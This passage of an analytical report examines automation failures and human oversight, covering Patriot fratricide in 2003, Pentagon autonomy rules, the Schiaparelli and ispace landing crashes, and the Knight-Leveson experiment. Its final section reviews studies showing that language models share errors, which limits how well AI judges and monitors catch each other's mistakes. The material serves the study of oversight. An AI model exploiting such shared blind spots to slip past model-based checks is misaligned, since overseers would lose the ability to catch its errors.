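A veto is useful only if the person who has it can find out that the machine is wrong. The Patriot operators who fired at the Tornado had a little time but poor information. The tactical director in the second shootdown apparently did not realise there was anything to veto, because he thought he was only getting ready. The Army's board maintained that he still had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley considered this hindsight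 bias, since the evidence was much easier to recognise once everyone knew the target was false.

Hawley's objection is persuasive. The tactical director gave a bad order, but commanders had created a procedure in which an ordinary instruction to prepare also fired a missile. The proposed reprimand fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone more closely than the Uber prosecution does, because the director was following his training and broke no obvious rule.

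US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shootdown, according to a Washington Post article also held in the AI Incident Database. The investigation attributed that shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." Hawley likewise traces the failure to designers, trainers and commanders, but responsibility spread over 25 years of development is hard to assign to anyone in particular.

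### A missed missile also kills

The best argument for automatic mode is that people can die when Patriot does not fire. In February 1991, a software timing error caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to lose track of an incoming Scud. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, many times more than died in the two shootdowns of 2003.

In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land, US Central Command told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

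The response to the F/A-18's loss shows the risk of restricting Patriot's fire too tightly. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. US units launched no more Patriots, and by luck they had no more ballistic missiles to stop.

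Hawley still supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than people can handle. Operators who trust the software too little can be dangerous in such an attack because they may slow the software down. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy attacks would need a largely automatic design, but considered it poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

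This suggests choosing the mode to suit the situation, which commanders can do hours or days ahead. They could let Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. That rule might have given the Tornado a better chance, but it would not have protected the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. A second sensor of a different kind would probably have checked that track better than another person looking at the same screen.

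### The remedies and later tests

The Defense Science Board recommended that the military repair the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises long before the war. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft and better sharing of radar information, because a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". It also wanted operators to have more control over engagements and to train on confusing scenarios with surprises.

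The British recommendations focused on catching IFF failures before they endangered an aircraft. Every aircraft would check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and engineers would modify the Tornado so that any failure triggered a cockpit warning. These simple measures could well have saved the crew, because a procedure already existed for aircraft with broken IFF and the airmen didn't know they needed it.

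The Army tested its improvements to Patriot in an operational exercise around 2006. It had rewritten much of the system's software and added a coordination centre at battalion level, partly because it no longer thought two people in a van should conduct engagements by themselves. Hawley helped evaluate the test. Crews completed the scheduled training but didn't reach the required performance, and friendly aircraft were still shot down "all-too-frequently" in simulated battles. Testers often rewrote scenarios to work around what the crews could not do.

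Even so, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems, and Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support it. The Army's procedures contributed to this, because its independent evaluator could require a plan to correct faulty equipment but not inadequate training. A fault that investigators had linked to three deaths could therefore appear in a test without anyone having to fix it.

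By 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors were teaching crews how to question a classification. The Army had also accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley calls perhaps the most important change. But training was not substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests, particularly when crews faced something they hadn't practised.

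The tests weaken the case for giving operators more control. Hawley himself considers reliable human supervision of such a complex system "an unreasonable performance expectation". Tighter classification criteria, working IFF and safe corridors look more promising because they prevent the bad choice from reaching the crew. A well-trained crew shouldn't be the main protection, but it is still worth having because these measures will not catch every error.

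### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a Patriot system in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

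The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but they need not control it manually. A commander could therefore satisfy the rule by approving the area, the period and the type of target in advance, much as Ghanem's envelope would allow.

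The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, which makes sense because the level of human judgement that suits a battery facing fifty missiles would be reckless for one under a busy flight path. But it also resembles "positive human control", the undefined requirement that Hawley found was easy to satisfy. The directive adds some firmer requirements. The military must train operators to understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the weapon's displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Designers must also let people intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

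Patriot would have struggled to meet these requirements in 2003. Its crews had not learned about its classification errors, and a battalion officer didn't realise that making a launcher ready would fire it. The requirements therefore address the right problems, but they will work only if someone is willing to withhold approval from a weapon that fails them.

### Review before the weapon is built

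The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Each time, the Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the official in charge of either research or procurement must agree. They examine the weapon's testing, safeguards and legality, among other things. The reviews give them months to consider decisions that the weapon may later make in seconds.

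It is hard to tell how well this works. In March 2019, more than six years after the rule's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, officials would no longer say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy about new weapons is reasonable, but the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and waivers without describing any weapon.

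The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode appears to qualify when it is defending a base, but whether a mobile battery in the field qualifies is debatable. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing and training requirements.

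The exemption is sensible in that such defences have existed for decades and protect people from attacks too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But it rests on two assumptions that failed in 2003. The first is that an operator can supervise the weapon, which Hawley's work gives strong reasons to doubt. The second is that the weapon will fire only at material targets, which depends on the software recognising them correctly. The Patriot crew believed they were shooting at a missile, but the target was an aircraft with two people inside. Systems with a record of killing the wrong people seem to need senior review at least as much as new ones do.

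Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons capable of acting autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how they are used. Those restrictions can be weak. The Army told Patriot crews in 1984 not to use automatic mode, but seven years later it was using that mode in combat. Reviewers should therefore judge a weapon by everything it can do, including in modes that its users say they won't use.

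### International talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to work out elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one government can block a binding rule.

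Many governments and campaigners want the rule to require "meaningful human control", while the United States has preferred to refer to appropriate human judgement. The Patriot case suggests that the choice of phrase matters less than it seems. An operator with a stop button could count as human control under a loosely written treaty, just as one did under the American rule. A stronger agreement would specify what operators must know, how much time they must have to intervene, and how often crews must succeed in realistic tests.

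### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before then. Annual reviews make sense when AI is changing this quickly, and three years is a long time to leave the definitions unchanged.

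The purpose of the rewrite is more worrying. It was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His concern for allies is well founded, since two of the three airmen killed in 2003 were British. Patriot's testers had found many of the problems in time, but the Army pressed ahead. Faster deployment would leave fewer chances to find such problems and increase the pressure to overlook them.

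The Pentagon has also been trying to remove limits set by the companies that supply its software. A new policy would require them to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. People can fairly object to a private company deciding how an elected government defends the country, but if suppliers can't set limits, the Pentagon's own reviewers have to do more of the oversight.

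The Pentagon may not have the staff to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. The office in charge of this since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

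## The Schiaparelli Mars lander, 2016: a decision no one could reach

The European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software calculated that it was already below ground. Nobody could have intervened, whereas a Patriot crew can at least try to stop a launch. ESA had sent the lander mainly to test landing technology for a later rover mission. It carried no crew, and nobody was hurt.

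On landing day, a radio signal took 9 minutes 45 seconds to travel between Mars and Earth, and the descent was expected to take less than six minutes. Baldwin, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *ExoMars Media kit*, told journalists in advance that mission control would not be able to intervene. Schiaparelli detected the atmosphere at 14:42:22 and hit the ground at 14:47:28. The first signal from inside the atmosphere could not reach Earth until 14:52:07, more than four and a half minutes after the crash, and an immediate reply would have reached Mars at about 15:02. Controllers had uploaded their last landing commands three days earlier.

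### From parachute to free fall

ESA's inspector general, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, chaired an inquiry into the crash. The times below come from the inquiry's public report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017, in *ExoMars 2016*), except the moment of saturation, which comes from a later reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 125 | The parachute deploys |
| 124 | The rotation sensor reaches its limit |
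| 85 | The front heat shield drops away |
| 69 | The radar switches on |
| 42 | The software starts using the radar despite a failed check |
| 39 | The parachute and rear shell separate |
| 37 | The thrusters start |
| 34 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 0 | Schiaparelli hits the ground at about 150 metres a second (540 km/h) |

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the capsule swinging violently. An inertial measurement unit was tracking the capsule's rotation and acceleration. It could measure rotation up to about 187.5 degrees a second, according to Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*. The capsule rotated faster than that, so the unit raised a saturation flag, which indicates that the true value is beyond its range. The flag stayed on for about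 a second.

During that second, the navigation software assumed the capsule was turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The software calculated orientation by adding each new rotation to the previous total, and one second at that rate adds 187.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen puts the resulting error at about 165 degrees, so the software would have calculated that the capsule was nearly upside down. The swinging soon died away, but the error remained in the total.

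### How a distance became a depth

Schiaparelli's radar measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's own axis. If the capsule hung straight down, this distance was its height. If it was tilted, the beam met the ground at a slant, and the software had to correct for the angle:

height = measured distance × cos(tilt).

The cosine is 1 when there is no tilt and 0 at 90 degrees, when the beam would be horizontal. Beyond 90 degrees it is negative. Eleven seconds before the parachute separated, the radar measured 4,764 metres, and Aboudan and colleagues calculate that the true tilt was about 5 degrees. The same distance gives very different heights if the tilt is wrong:

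| Tilt used in the calculation | Calculated height |
|---|---|
| 5° (about the true value) | 4,746 m |
| 60° | 2,382 m |
| 90° | 0 m |
| 120° | −2,382 m |
| 165° | −4,602 m |

The software's tilt estimate may have been a few degrees above or below 165, because the capsule's true tilt could have added to the error or partly cancelled it. Either way, the software calculated that the lander was roughly four and a half kilometres underground.

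The software was designed to release the parachute below a certain height, normally about 1.2 km, so the negative height triggered the release. It was also designed to switch off the thrusters when the lander's energy, calculated from its height and vertical speed, was low enough for touchdown. In Mars's gravity, the negative potential energy at −3.6 km is about five times the kinetic energy of a descent at 75 metres a second, so the calculated total was negative. The thrusters therefore stopped as soon as their control logic allowed, after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The software began starting up the instruments for work on the surface while the lander was still falling.

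### A check on the wrong sensor

Before using the radar for navigation, Schiaparelli's software ran a plausibility check to test whether the radar's measurements made sense. It compared the speed and altitude derived from the radar with those derived from the inertial unit. The two sets of values disagreed for more than five seconds, so the check correctly detected a problem.

Engineers had programmed the software to use the radar anyway after such a delay, because landing was impossible without it. This is sensible if only the radar could be wrong, but the radar was working. The software combined the radar's correct distances with the wrong tilt, and it had no rule requiring it to recheck the tilt.

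No rule rejected a negative altitude either. Tolker-Nielsen explains that the engineers had planned for radar faults but treated the orientation estimate as perfect. They had not planned for saturation because they expected the capsule to rotate well below the sensor's limit. Constant funding shortages had led the project to replace duplicated electronics with a single set, and launch opportunities to Mars come only every 26 months. The inquiry board thought the resulting pressure had encouraged "undue shortcuts" in how the software detected and recovered from faults.

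It recommended some simple checks. Altitude cannot be negative, and a lander cannot drop from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. The estimated orientation was just as implausible, because a radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground.

Rejecting the altitude would have helped only if the software had something better to use, and it probably did. The radar had four beams, and on flat ground the differences between the distances they measure reveal the lander's tilt. Aboudan and colleagues used this method after the crash to obtain the 5-degree figure, from measurements the lander took before releasing its parachute. The inquiry likewise believed that the equipment on board might have achieved a landing even after the saturation, although nobody had designed or tested the software for it.

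There was also time to try, because the lander was still nearly 4 km up when the parachute separated. It was descending at about 79 metres a second, and at that speed it would have taken roughly half a minute more to reach the planned release height. Keeping the parachute a little longer would have done no harm at that height, but releasing it could not be undone. As with Cruise's robotaxi after it had stopped, the engineers had let the software take a dangerous step before it needed to.

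### The opposite mistake on the Moon

On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. The descent went as planned until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The laser rangefinder correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude. ispace (2023) found that the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the rangefinder's altitude data.

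The lander then slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as it should just before touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. At that speed, the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel and fell, hitting the Moon at more than 100 metres a second.

Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told SpaceNews that rejecting the rangefinder had been a deliberate choice, meant to make the system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". NASA navigators use similar tests. In a common version, the software rejects a measurement when

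|measured value − expected value| > *k* × *σ*,

where *σ* is the typical size of the difference if everything is working and *k* is a limit chosen by the designers, often about 3. If *σ* were 100 metres and *k* were 3, for example, the software would reject any altitude more than 300 metres from the one it expected. This would catch many faulty readings, but it would also reject a correct reading over a 3 km cliff.

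Such a test can also make an error permanent. Once the software ignores the sensor, nothing corrects its estimate, so it keeps rejecting later readings even when they are correct. In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) stress that the software needs an accurate measure of its own uncertainty, partly so that it rejects only the measurements it should. They also recommend a command that lets people override the automatic rejection, and a backup estimate of the spacecraft's path that later measurements have not altered.

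An override might conceivably have saved the ispace lander. A signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second, and the lander stayed in contact until it crashed, but someone would have had to recognise the error and send the command while the lander still had enough fuel to land. The same command to Schiaparelli, at Mars, would have arrived long after it crashed.

### Trusting or rejecting a surprise

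Swapping the two rules would not have made both landers safe. If ispace's software had gone back to the rangefinder after a lasting disagreement, it would probably have corrected its altitude. But if Schiaparelli's software had rejected the radar, it would have had to rely on the inertial unit, whose altitude estimate was also wrong because of the orientation error.

Always trusting the sensor would also be unsafe, because sensors fail. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced the loss to a problem with the lander's laser rangefinder. According to Moon Monday, this was a different model from the first lander's, and it gave correct readings only from about a kilometre above the surface, too late for the lander to slow down. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* reports that the company expected to spend about $10 million more on later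 missions for a more robust landing system and further tests.

When two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, and the software needs other evidence to tell which. For ispace, that evidence could have been a map showing the crater rim on the lander's route. For Schiaparelli, it could have been the radar's other beams or the time since the parachute opened. Having several programs vote on Schiaparelli's altitude would not have helped if they had all used the same wrong tilt.

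If the software still cannot determine which estimate is right, it should favour the action that leaves more chance to correct a mistake. For Schiaparelli, that would have meant keeping the parachute until it had to be released. The choice is harder for a lander hovering on its engines, because waiting uses up the fuel it needs to land.

### What the simulations left out

No one could help Schiaparelli during its descent, so a safe landing depended on the work done beforehand. Its engineers had verified the landing mainly through Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a descent many times while randomly varying conditions such as the wind. The parachute model used in these simulations left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area that occur at supersonic speeds. The inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the violent swinging. Because every simulated descent shared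 this omission, effectively a common-cause failure in the testing, running more of them would not have exposed it.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later simulated the parachute with a more detailed model, and in a substantial number of runs the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit. The inquiry concluded that rotation fast enough to saturate the sensor was "to be expected". The laboratory knew what had gone wrong when it ran the simulations, but NASA's earlier flights and wind-tunnel tests had already suggested the same conclusion. The project's own simulations had also produced rates above 150 degrees a second. The engineers should therefore have examined the worst case, but they did not.

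The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but the inquiry found that this test would have missed the problem because it was to take place below the speed of sound. A much simpler test, measuring how long the instrument's saturation flag lasted, would probably have been enough. The engineers believed that it lasted 15 milliseconds. If they had been right, the flag would have added less than 3 degrees to the orientation estimate at the maximum rate, and the inquiry thought the landing would probably have succeeded. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the project accepted the instrument, and nobody tested how the instrument behaved at saturation after delivery.

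The instrument worked normally, and the flight software met its specification. The software reproduced a sign error from the specification, but later tests showed that this had not affected the outcome. Checking the code against its requirements would not have prevented the crash, because the requirements contributed to it.

ispace's reviewers also missed a problem, because the company changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021. The original site was a plain with few craters. Ujiie said the company moved it "to maximize the benefit of the mission", for itself and for the customers whose equipment it was carrying. Its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements. That seems right, since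 a program can be safe over a plain and unsafe over a crater without a line of it changing.

The Schiaparelli inquiry blamed project decisions and did not single out any individual. Five of its 11 members were current or former ESA staff, so it was less independent than ESA's label "external" suggests. But the other members included experts from NASA, the French and German space agencies and several universities, and the report describes the project's failings frankly. The inquiry's recommendations included worst-case analysis, validation of instrument models by the instruments' suppliers, and a review of the parachute model by NASA specialists.

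Jan Woerner, ESA's director general, said that if the sensor had not saturated and the lander had touched down safely, ESA would probably not have found the other weaknesses. That would have been dangerous for the rover mission, which was to reuse much of the guidance design and base its parachute model on Schiaparelli's. A successful landing would have seemed to prove both sound.

### The data that survived

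The inquiry could trace the failure because Schiaparelli had transmitted data throughout its descent. *We're listening* (Ormston, 2016) described how ESA arranged for several receivers to follow the lander down. A radio telescope in India could detect only the faint signal, and the orbiter Mars Express could record changes in the signal's frequency, which showed how the lander's speed changed. The Trace Gas Orbiter, which had carried Schiaparelli to Mars, recorded the data itself while firing its engine to enter orbit.

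The connection carried only 8 kilobits a second. The navigation software updated its estimates 100 times a second, but the lander sent its orientation 10 times a second and its position once a second. It stored the rest to transmit after landing, and the crash destroyed that data. Hot gas around the capsule also blocked the signal for most of a minute during entry. Enough data still got through for engineers to reproduce the failure in a computer simulation within five weeks, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

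The inquiry recommended choosing which measurements to send live based on the phase of the descent, because the most useful ones when the parachute opens differ from those needed near the ground. If a machine's mistake destroys it, how much anyone can learn from the failure depends on which measurements it sent.

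## The Knight-Leveson experiment: whether several programs can check each other

When there is no time for people to review a decision, a machine could run several programs that process the same readings and vote within milliseconds. Computer scientists proposed this method, called N-version programming, in the 1970s. Separate programmers write N programs to one specification, and the machine runs them all at once and acts on the majority's answer. How much the vote helps depends on how often the programs are wrong at the same time.

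### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each of three programs answers wrongly with probability *p*, and that their failures are independent, meaning that one program's failure makes another's no more likely. Exactly two of them fail with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three possible pairs, and all three fail with probability *p*³. The majority is wrong in either case, so its error rate is

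3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* = 0.01, this comes to about 0.0003, some 34 times better than one program.

If a tenth of each program's failures are instead common to all three, perhaps because a sentence in the specification misled every programmer, the programs fail together at a rate of 0.001, and voting cannot correct these failures. The remaining failures, at 0.009 for each program, are independent and add about 0.0002 to the majority's failure rate. The majority then fails at a rate of about 0.0012, which is only about 8 times lower than the rate for one program.

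| Programs voting | Error rate if failures are independent | Error rate if a tenth are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Adding two programs and taking a vote makes the result 30 times more reliable if the programs fail independently, but barely helps if they share some failures. In that case, even a hundred programs could not bring the failure rate below 0.001.

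### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the mid-1980s John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how they asked students in advanced computing classes, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, to write the same program. Of the 26 who filled in a questionnaire, 14 were undergraduates and 12 were graduate students. Most had worked in computing for a few months, although a few had years of professional experience.

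The program was for a simple anti-missile system and did a job similar to that of Patriot's software. It read up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain echoes fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

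They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. For each case, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, the last of which was the launch decision, and any wrong result counted as a failure. The cases represented unusual radar events. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would equal about twenty years of use.

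Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. The worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1%. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed in 1,255 cases. To find how many to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate the probability that none would fail on a given case, *P*₀, and the probability that exactly one would, *P*₁. The probability of two or more independent failures is then

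*P*more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

Over a million cases this predicts about 126 coincidences, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson measured the gap in standard deviations:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*more) / √(*nP*more(1 − *P*more)),

where *K* is the number of coincidences and *n* the number of cases. A *z* above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The result was 100.51.

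The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one program from Irvine failed on all of those cases too. Given how often the Irvine program failed, chance would probably have produced no shared failures. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the two universities are on opposite sides of the country.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

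Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one student programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, so better wording would not have prevented the mistake.

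Programs can also fail together without containing the same fault, even if their programmers worked separately, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem credits this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 inputs in 100 are hard, that each program fails on a random half of those, and that no program fails on anything else. Each program then fails once in 100 inputs. On a hard input, the voting formula with *p* = 0.5 gives 0.5, so the majority also fails half the time. Over all inputs, the majority therefore fails once in 100, as often as one program alone.

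Random testing can easily miss this because most inputs are easy. A robot's hard inputs also tend to be the ones that matter most, such as a person in an unusual position or a sensor reading outside its normal range.

### The critics and the reply

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

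Avizienis dismissed the students' work as a "casual programming process" and argued that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed at an average rate of 0.0007, far lower than the published rates from the UCLA experiments. They had let each student choose a method, which ought to make the programs more varied.

The UCLA group also claimed different results. In its experiment, only one pair was identical among the 82 faults it removed from six programs before accepting them. But a voter compares the programs' answers, so its reliability depends on how often they fail on the same input, which the group had not tested. The critics also argued that the missile task was smaller and gave the programs less room to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that it was the UCLA group's long specification that limited the differences.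 It ran to 64 pages, compared with six for the missile program, and prescribed many of the algorithms.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match, because no majority forms if they differ. Knight and Leveson countered that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. Joseph's objection holds for a machine with a safe fallback action, which can make good use of a split vote, but not for a machine that has to act. When the question is yes or no, such as whether to launch or whether to brake, two wrong answers always match.

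The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in it. The objection to the scale of Knight and Leveson's experiment is still partly valid, because its programs averaged only 554 lines and were written by students. Knight and Leveson limited their finding to the one application they tested. They doubted that professionals would necessarily do better, and noted that a participant with more than ten years' experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with no experience.

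### Why a vote can still help

Voting reduced failures even though the programs did not fail independently. Groups of three programs from the experiment failed at an average rate of 0.00004, roughly 17 times less often than single programs. If the failures had been independent, the recorded rates imply that groups would have failed at a rate of about 0.000001, more than 600 times less often than single programs. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated how much safer voting made the system.

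This matters most when the required failure rate is too low to test. For critical aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard in practice is at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In theory, three independent programs that each failed once in 55,000 hours (about six years) would meet it. But nearly all the claimed safety would come from assuming that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

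Deliberately using different methods may work better than leaving diversity to chance. Ghanem cites a proof by Littlewood and Miller that such forced diversity can, in principle, make joint failures even rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100 inputs, one only in darkness and the other only in glare, they never fail together. Two independent programs with the same failure rate would fail together once in 10,000 inputs. It is difficult, however, to find methods whose weaknesses really are opposite.

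A checker can also perform a simpler task than the program it checks. It might test whether a reading is physically possible, which Schiaparelli's software did not do for altitude, or override a complex controller only when a crash is close. Such a monitor has fewer ways to fail and is less likely to fail in the same way as the controller.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Writing a program several times was expensive in the 1980s, but AI can now do it cheaply, which makes N-version programming attractive again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. In a further test of a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with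 115 expected by chance. Many programs had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the 387. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting protects well against a single bad program but much less against a mistake that many programs share.

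Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, it achieved 27%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions, but no combination beat the best single model.

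Models that answer questions directly also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they may still be better checkers, but another good model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

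Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because answers were counted as right if they matched what most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the items.

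That is less of a problem with questions that have a definite answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong, so any system that picks one of their answers must miss at least those 17 too. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of problems, so measuring checkers two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together.

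The most encouraging result comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems, and agreed on one in only 6 of 198 science questions. This is compatible with Chen's result, because Chen also counted problems on which the models gave different wrong answers. When a problem has many possible answers, models that are wrong often disagree, and the disagreement is a useful warning.

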